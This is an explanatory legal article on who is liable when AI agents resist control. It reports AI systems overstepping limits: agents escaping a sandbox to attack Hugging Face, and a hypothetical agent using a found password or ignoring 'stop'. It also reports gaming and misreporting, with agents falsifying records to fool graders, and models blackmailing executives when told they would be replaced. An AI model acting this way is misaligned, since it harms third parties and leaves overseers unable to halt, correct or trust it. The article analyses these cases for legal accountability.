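# Legal liability of AI developers for systems that resist human control

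## Loss of control and legal liability explained

Legal liability for AI systems that resist human control concerns who is legally responsible when an advanced AI system acts outside the limits people set for it and harms someone. Those found liable may have to pay compensation or a fine, and individuals can go to prison. Liability could fall on the company that built the system, the business or person that deployed it, and the people who run those companies. Very few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts, so lawyers mostly reason from rules that judges and legislatures made for other things, such as careless drivers, faulty machines and dangerous animals.

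### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data and that turns inputs into outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That definition is too imprecise for a statute, so some statutes use the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. In the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

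An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or using websites, rather than only producing text. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, adds that an agent plans towards a goal and adapts over many steps with little or no human oversight. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to test and release it. The deployer is the person or company that puts the model to use. One company can be both, for instance when it runs its own agents on its own computers. The user is whoever gives the instructions, often an employee of the deployer.

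In the broad sense that matters for liability, loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its limits and the people responsible do not stop it in time. Safety researchers often mean something much more serious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions or operate beyond their intended scope. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, compared many definitions and found no agreement among them. They proposed three grades: "deviation", which does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which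 does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

A lawsuit needs only a deviation. One business with ruined records can sue, whether or not the episode put anyone else in danger.

An AI system resists control when it evades, disables or works around limits, monitoring or shutdown. The term does not imply that the system is conscious. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. A court can do the same, because a claimant must prove what the system did and what people did about it.

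### Malfunction, misuse, overreach and obstruction

A hypothetical case helps separate four situations that people often confuse. An accounting firm subscribes to an office agent that runs on a frontier model. An employee asks the agent to free up space on a crowded drive, and it begins deleting a client's tax records. The employee types "stop", but the agent keeps deleting, and by the time someone cuts off its access, the files and their backups are gone.

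Perhaps a software bug kept the stop message from reaching the process that was deleting the files. This would be a malfunction, because the system failed to work as its makers intended and none of its behaviour was aimed at getting around the limit it broke.

Perhaps the employee had a grudge against the client, told the agent to wipe the records and typed "stop" afterwards for show. This would be misuse, because the agent did what the employee wanted and the wrongful act was giving the instruction.

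Suppose an agent clearing space on a full drive reaches a folder it has no permission to open, finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to continue. This can be called overreach, because the system exceeds its limits to finish its task. Overreach is closely related to "reward hacking", which *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes as a system optimising an outcome in a way its developers did not intend. Overreach has already happened outside the laboratory. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) mentions the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

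In the last version, the agent disabled the stop function, or reported that it had stopped while a second process went on deleting. This is obstruction, meaning behaviour directed against the people trying to halt or correct the system. Resisting control, as defined above, covers both obstruction and overreach in which the agent works around a barrier. Obstruction and overreach can be hard to tell apart afterwards, and the developer or deployer usually owns the logs that would show which occurred.

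The client has lost the same files in all four versions, but the law may treat the versions differently because they differ in how much a human controlled the outcome and how well the developer could have foreseen it. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) treats these two factors as central to tort law on AI and argues that courts can generally allocate responsibility when either the user's control is high or the harm was clearly foreseeable to the developer. An agent that carries on after "stop" has removed most of the user's control, so the main question becomes what the developer could foresee.

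Misuse puts a deliberate human act between the developer and the harm. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the modern trend in the United States is to treat such an act as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable. The paper predicts that courts will differ from state to state, as they have over the liability of gun manufacturers for shootings. English law appears to draw a similar line. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) examines harm that nobody set out to cause. It is a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes guidance on English law. Whittaker, who contributed to the statement, summarises its reading of the law in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A developer or deployer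 will probably not be liable for what a bad actor does with a system, unless the danger was obvious. If the system acted autonomously, the developer or deployer probably will be liable, except for harm that the developer or deployer could not have foreseen.

Much therefore depends on what counts as foreseeable, and the evidence on that point is accumulating against developers. The Law Commission describes research in which one developer gave 16 advanced models access to email and sensitive information in a simulated business. After being told that they would be replaced or that the company's objectives had changed, some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information, even when expressly instructed not to. A developer that knows of such results will struggle to argue that obstruction was unimaginable. But a defendant would rightly argue that a staged test is weaker evidence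 that a particular office product would wipe a particular client's files.

Obstruction can also matter in law before it injures anyone. Under Senate Bill 53, a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring can count as a "critical safety incident" even if no one is injured, provided that it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the harm to the accounting firm's client would not qualify.

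### Civil and criminal liability

Civil liability is liability to another party, usually for money. The injured person or company brings the case and is called the "claimant" in England or the "plaintiff" in the United States. They normally have to prove that their claim is more likely true than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. Public authorities can also bring civil cases, for example to obtain a court order or a financial penalty.

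A defendant who is criminally liable can be punished. A public prosecutor usually brings the charge and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intent or recklessness, and ordinary carelessness is seldom enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites the English test for criminal negligence, under which the defendant's conduct must show "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime. The same event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case, and a company that avoids conviction can still lose the civil suit.

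Most civil claims over AI accidents are likely to be in contract or tort. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue for compensation. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Someone suing for negligence normally has to show four things.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American tort law imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, and that a company owes it to all those whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. No contract is necessary, so an AI developer can owe a duty to an accounting firm's client of whom it has never heard. In California the duty is statutory: the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the Civil Code's rule that people answer for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or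 skill".
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat departures from safety statutes and industry standards as strong evidence of this.
- **Causation.** The breach led to the harm. The usual starting point is the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises. Bodily injury and broken property plainly qualify. Deleted data are less certain, because courts have differed over whether they count as damaged property or as a purely financial loss, for which negligence law gives narrower protection.

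Causation is the legal issue that agents complicate most. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a chatbot drafting an email with an agent calling outside tools and other programs. The chatbot's causal chain is short, because the draft goes nowhere until the person who asked for it chooses to send it. The agent's chain is long and branching, and may be opaque to both user and developer. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes a task passing from one agent to thousands of subagents, until no human can easily reconstruct the decisions.

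Some forms of liability do not require a breach of duty, so the defendant is liable even if it was careful. Others require a product defect. Both ease the claimant's burden, but someone must still connect the defendant to the harm.

### Why the defendant is a person or a company

The client cannot sue the office agent because an AI system is not a legal person. Only legal persons, meaning human beings and bodies such as companies, can owe duties, own money and stand trial. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says that tort law still treats AI systems like any other object that can cause harm. The Law Commission raises legal personality for AI as a possible, radical reform but does not propose it.

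The word "agent" can mislead here. A human agent, such as an estate agent or a broker, acts for someone else and owes that person loyalty and care, and the law provides remedies if the agent breaches those duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent cannot owe any duties, so they have to move to somebody else, such as the deployer. Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, does not fit AI systems for a similar reason. Whittaker explains that the rule requires a wrong by another legal person, and an AI system cannot commit one. The employer is still liable if a human employee was careless in using the AI.

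Defendants might try to use the system's lack of legal status by arguing that it acted on its own and no person did anything wrong. From January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer of the office agent could therefore argue that the accounting firm was at fault, but not that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

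### Who might answer for the deleted files

The client's simplest claim is against the accounting firm that deployed the agent, because the two have a contract. In it, the firm may have promised to keep the records safe or to handle them with reasonable care. A negligence claim against the firm would depend on how it had set up the agent, including whether tidying the drive required permission to delete client records, whether the agent could reach the backups, and whether anyone could quickly cut off its access. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting a system's permissions to the minimum its task requires. This is an old principle in computer security, and a firm that ignored it would have to explain why.

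The earlier facts that matter against the developer include whether its tests had shown agents continuing after a stop command, what it did about those results, and whether it warned customers. Under the English statement that Whittaker summarises, the maker of a narrowly targeted application is more exposed to liability than the developer of a general-purpose model, which in most circumstances is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But an agent could ignore "stop" in almost any use, which makes it harder for the model's developer to argue that it could not have anticipated the accounting firm's use. If a separate company built the office product on top of the developer's model, that company is another possible defendant.

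The employee's responsibility depends on the instruction, how soon the deletions became visible and how quickly the employee then ordered the agent to stop. An employee who gave a sensible instruction and tried to stop the agent at once has done little wrong, but one who ignored warnings for an hour may share the blame, and the firm would usually be liable for that carelessness. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's architecture prevents users from seeing what subagents are doing, a user's failure to intervene cannot break the chain of causation, because the developer's design choice made that failure foreseeable.

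Developers have reason to want a human supervisor. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that a person placed "in the loop" to catch errors can end up shielding the company that made the system, because the company can point to human error. She also argues that contracts increasingly require customers to supervise AI they cannot understand. Such terms may limit what the accounting firm can recover from the developer, but they would not ordinarily bind the client, who never agreed to them.

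Criminal charges are unlikely in most versions of this scenario. If the employee had the agent wipe the records out of spite, a prosecutor could charge the employee with deliberately destroying data. If the agent malfunctioned, overreached or obstructed the order to stop, no one intended the deletion, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company was reckless, or find an offence that does not require a guilty mind.

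A company is a legal person and normally answers for its own debts and offences, so a chief executive is not liable merely for holding the post. In a civil case, however, the executive could count as a participant in the wrong if they saw test results in which agents ignored the stop command, had the power to delay the release and approved it anyway. For certain American offences, the power to prevent the violation can be enough to convict an officer, without proof that the officer took part.

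## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, a real case raised many of the same questions as the hypothetical case of the accounting firm's office agent, but on a larger scale. OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack into computer systems when hundreds of agents running on those models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

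Most of the public facts come from two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI wrote one of them, with help from outside advisers. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. It took no payment apart from free credits for running OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. METR looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Its report is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand depends largely on OpenAI's own statements.

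### What the agents did

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that block hacking in its commercial products. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

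Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found other agents doing the same. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR counted about 1,200 of them exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which took place mainly between 11 and 13 July.

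OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but that they assumed an automated scorer would also read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a scorer. METR's explanation is more specific than OpenAI's, and it draws on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. But METR relied on AI systems it calls "often-unreliable" for much of the reading.

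Which of these explanations is correct makes little difference to liability. Under both, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents exceeded their limits to pass a test. The episode is therefore mainly a case of overreach, though the agents also researched how to falsify their own records, which is closer to obstruction. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that the agents directed these efforts at the automated graders and that it saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

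At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, obtained credentials for internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines. They also used accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

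Nobody was physically hurt. Hugging Face's losses probably consist of exposed data and the cost of investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and repairing its systems. A negligence claim would therefore face uncertainty about how courts treat harm to data.

The attack was a loss of control by any broad definition, because OpenAI did not know while it was happening that there was anything to stop. The last activity against Hugging Face was on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious behaviour on its own systems until 19 July. It connected the two the next day and told the public on 21 July. METR could not explain why many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July.

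### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI traces the first warnings to 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training that could not complete its task offline attacked an internal software service in a failed attempt to reach the internet. Within a week, other agents were using the same service to leave one another notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and around then an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. Also in May, agents twice used Hugging Face credentials that they had found exposed online.

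On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were scanning OpenAI's internal network and exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued until 4 July, when it overloaded the software service and took it down. A day later, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and added restrictions. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

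Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this record that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. It also says the agents that reached Hugging Face exploited a different and previously unknown weakness, and attributes their behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

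Those points give OpenAI a real but limited defence. A claimant usually has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact technical route. By 5 July OpenAI's staff had seen agents in this same test break through internal barriers and take over a system the agents were only permitted to use. It is less clear that anyone had reason to expect an attack on an outside company. The misuse of Hugging Face credentials in May would be strong evidence that they did, but OpenAI describes it as part of a later reconstruction, so staff may not have known about it in time. The ignorance of senior leaders would help an executive defending a personal claim much more than it would help the company, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

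OpenAI also found that its commercial safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is reassuring about the products it sells, but a claimant could use it to show that OpenAI already had a tool for detecting the attack and was not running it on its most dangerous experiments. OpenAI had a reason to switch off the filters that refuse hacking tasks, since the test measured hacking. That reason applies less easily to a monitor that would have alerted staff when an agent left the test.

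### Incidents at other developers

Developers other than OpenAI have also had models escape tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* refers to several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of sandboxes inside frontier AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, reported in October that no harm had resulted. If there had been harm, the maintainer's possible defendants would have been Anthropic, which trained the model, and the institute, which designed the test. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI did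 both, so it cannot blame a separate deployer.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not sue. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he then asked OpenAI to publish the full record of the agents' actions and to make a commitment worth $100 million, which TechSpot describes as computing power for building defences.

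A lack of malice would not have defeated a negligence claim. It matters more in criminal law, because hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access. A proposed new offence for companies is intended to fill that gap. Without a claim from Hugging Face, no court will decide for now whether OpenAI owed it a duty of care or what Hugging Face's losses were worth.

A coalition of state attorneys general pursued the matter instead, demanding information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, gives the coalition's view that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly. It describes the model as one that OpenAI "released", although OpenAI kept the research model for internal use only. The distinction matters legally because much AI legislation focuses on models that the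 public can use.

### The gap in incident reporting

The states had to ask because OpenAI may have had no duty to tell them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), first published by the legal site Lawfare in July, examines the three state laws that require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident": California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315. All three use the same definition, which lists four kinds of incident. Three of those kinds require at least a bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify as any of those.

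The remaining kind is deception that subverts a developer's controls. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably happened outside such a test, because ExploitGym measures hacking against assigned targets and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings on falsified records, published a month later, make deception easier to show. OpenAI could still reply that fooling an automated grader is different from subverting the company's monitoring.

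Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in a model's abilities increases the potential for catastrophe to some degree, and that an intrusion with limited financial harm falls far short of mass injury. One could answer that 700 agents coordinating an attack without their developer's knowledge is a plausible early version of something much worse. The statute's wording allows both readings, so Arnold and Llerena say only that the answer is "arguably" no.

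More broadly, they criticise these laws for making the duty to report depend on facts, such as whether an incident involved deception or showed an increased risk, that may become clear only after the kind of investigation a report is supposed to prompt. Even a mandatory report need contain little more than a date and a short summary. They recommend lowering the reporting threshold to include unexpected behaviour and security failures, covering models that developers use only internally, and giving agencies powers to update the rules and investigate. To limit the burden, they would allow periodic and aggregated reports for most incidents and protect confidential information.

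OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. That does not prove European law required it to. In California, state senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if it had become law. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the attack they have called for a stronger version of SB 53.

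A weak reporting rule also weakens liability, because an injured party can hardly sue over an intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face did not know this until OpenAI told it.

### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He sued in San Francisco Superior Court seven weeks later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and leaves room to add up to 100 more. It names no executive, unlike Florida's June suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. California makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but has not yet had to prove them.

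Bonta chose two legal theories that do not depend on Hugging Face's cooperation. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it protects consumers and the public as well as competitors. Under this law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even without the proof of intent to deceive that ordinary fraud requires.

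The other theory is public nuisance, an interference with a right that a community or a large number of people share. Blocking a public road and polluting a river are traditional examples. A court can order whoever is responsible to "abate" the nuisance, that is, to end it or remove the danger.

California's main factual claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, deliberately removed their protections during experiments, and tested them without proper oversight in an environment with known flaws. The state rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI as science fiction, which is consistent with the Civil Code rule that bars a developer from pleading that its system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI's account of May, June and early July supports much of the claim that there were warning signs. It gives less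 support to the claim that OpenAI knew about the flaw that mattered in its test environment, since the company repaired the weakness it had found.

California also alleges deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, while breaking its internal policies and continuing experiments after evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue may be the state's best evidence for this. Much will depend on how OpenAI worded its assurances, because a specific statement that staff monitored every test would be much easier to disprove than a general promise to take safety seriously.

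The best-known allegation is that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Because definitions of loss of control vary widely, these incidents could include many small deviations that staff quickly contained. California says it cannot tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has refused to provide details and has answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents.

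The complaint describes some of the other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists intrusions or interference at RubyGems (a software code repository), a German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and the taking of data from Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The dates of these incidents are critical to California's case because an incident that OpenAI knew about before July would help prove that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. An incident it discovered later could show only that the danger was continuing, which would still support an order to abate it.

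California and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says in its August report that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff then contacted Hugging Face, and that the two companies matched their evidence on 20 July. In both versions, OpenAI found out about a week after the attack had ended.

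The nuisance claim looks harder to win. California argues that a future escape could put at risk almost any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. OpenAI can answer that the attacks harmed particular organisations, which could each sue, and that a risk to many separate computer owners is different from interference with something the public holds in common. In the state's favour, agents that choose their own targets put an indefinite number of people at risk, most of whom have no way of knowing it or protecting themselves.

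*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's response, a statement to CNBC. The company said that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also make it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

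Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on them.

### What the penalties could amount to

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500, the maximum, for each violation by each defendant.

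The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. Counting each automated action in the attack would give a very large number. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports more than 17,000 such actions, citing Hugging Face's disclosure. SecurityBrief UK more cautiously describes the same figure as recorded events in a log that Hugging Face analysed. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The table applies the maximum penalty to several ways of counting violations.

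| What counts as one violation | Number | One defendant | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alleged loss of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded attack action, early count | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Each recorded attack action, later count | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

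The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion. A penalty of $42.5 million would be about 0.4% of that, or a little over nine hours of revenue. Even this total assumes that every command an agent tried counts as a separate business practice of OpenAI's, since business practices are what the law penalises. A judge may be reluctant to count that way, particularly when most of the commands failed. The deception claim could produce a larger penalty if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who received one. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so counting by customer would give an enormous theoretical maximum, which a court would be unlikely to impose in full.

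Requiring OpenAI to surrender profits may add little for the attack itself, because OpenAI was not selling the research model. California would have to connect the profits to something customers paid for, such as products they bought after reading misleading safety assurances.

A court order could affect OpenAI more than any of the more likely penalties. It could dictate how the company isolates and monitors its experiments, and therefore how quickly it can develop new models. OpenAI can argue that it has already dealt with the danger, because it disabled ExploitGym in July, stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and began rebuilding its test environment. To obtain an order, California will probably need to show that the risk remains despite those changes. The most obvious place to look for evidence is the details of the 80 incidents, which California says OpenAI is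 withholding.

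## The case for holding developers responsible, and who makes it

Leading AI researchers called for legal liability almost three years before the attack on Hugging Face. Their first request, in October 2023, covered only companies, and only harms that a company could foresee and prevent. The broadest request, from March 2026, would add criminal penalties for some executives.

### What researchers have asked for

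On 24 October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain, two dozen experts released a short paper and a policy supplement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who had each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Mukherjee, reporting for Reuters, quoted their demand that governments ensure "companies are legally liable for harms from their frontier AI systems", provided that the harms "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". The news site Common Dreams reported in *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now* that the group wanted to hold both developers and owners of frontier AI accountable. The group did not ask for individual executives to be held liable.

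*Science* published a revised version of the short paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) on 20 May 2024. The revision still limited liability to foreseeable and preventable harms, but added that developers should also answer for harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful systems "whose behavior they cannot predict". This clause rules out the argument that nobody can foresee what an unpredictable system will do, because a developer that knows its system is unpredictable has already foreseen the relevant danger. The researchers also wanted developers to be liable if their safety claims later proved false. They were otherwise cautious, asking regulators to clarify responsibilities under existing liability law and treating liability as one safeguard among several.

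In their *Letter to CA state leadership* of 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported California's SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They cited its lack of strict liability for catastrophes as proof that it was moderate, and did not ask for strict liability to be added.

About a month later, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) published a longer letter, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which explained when a developer would have to pay under the bill. The model must have caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million in damage or some equally grave harm. It must also have cost more than $100 million and taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The developer would have to pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care and a search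 engine or a weak model could not have served just as well. Nothing public suggests that Hugging Face's losses were close to $500 million, so this part of the bill would probably not have applied to the July 2026 attack.

Hinton also signed a statement from employees of AI companies, which Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September. The passages Axios quotes call for testing and reasonable safeguards and do not mention liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that its successor, SB 53, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

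The researchers then supported a compromise that would give up some developer liability in exchange for outside scrutiny. In a letter dated 17 April 2025 and published by the organisation Fathom (2025), Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed California's Senate Bill 813, which proposed a voluntary scheme. Developers that joined would follow safety standards written by independent bodies and receive "certain legal protections" in return. In a post of 6 November 2025, Bengio (2025) called liability insurance for AI developers "an option worth considering". The Financial Times article he shared had a stronger headline, which said he wanted to force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance.

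*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) goes furthest. It would make developers and deployers liable for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls, and set time limits for suing that allow for harms that emerge slowly. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Bengio, Russell and Lessig endorsed the declaration, as did people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published by the organisers, 72% said AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. However, one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that some of the liability provisions would need elaboration before they could become policy.

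Other well-known statements by these researchers concern the danger but not who should pay for it, so someone could accept them all and still prefer licences or a ban to lawsuits. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, Wood (2026) reports that Hinton called the risk of losing control significant and said experts were guessing at the odds. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports Bengio's call for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) appeals to the consciences of laboratory staff. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) covers a similar warning from Russell about agents.

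### The argument in five premises

None of these statements sets out the whole case for developer liability, but together they suggest an argument with five premises.

1. Developers cannot yet ensure that their most capable systems will stay under control.
2. Developers know this.
3. Developers are better placed than anyone else to reduce the risk.
4. The people who are harmed did not accept the risk.
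5. An AI system cannot answer for the harm itself.

The conclusion is that developers should answer for it.

### Whether developers can control their systems

Bengio and colleagues give several technical reasons to doubt that developers can guarantee control. The rewards that developers use in training usually fail to capture everything they want, which can lead to reward hacking. Training data never include every situation the system will meet. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and an advanced model might behave differently during testing.

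The attack on Hugging Face is evidence from practice that OpenAI did not control its agents, but it does not show that OpenAI could not have controlled them. By OpenAI's own account, its commercial safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The difference affects which kind of liability fits. If an available precaution would have stopped the agents, a claimant can argue that OpenAI was negligent. If no available precaution would have stopped them, even a careful developer would have failed, and the researchers' 2023 wording might excuse the developer because the harm was not preventable. But a developer can always prevent the harm by not running the system, and the clause added in 2024 makes sense only if that option counts as prevention.

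A critic could reply that no manufacturer can guarantee safety. Cars crash and medicines have side effects, yet their makers do not pay for every injury. The premise is therefore persuasive only if the remaining risk from frontier systems is unusually large or unusually hard to measure. Hinton's remark that experts are guessing at the odds is better evidence that the risk is hard to measure than that it is large.

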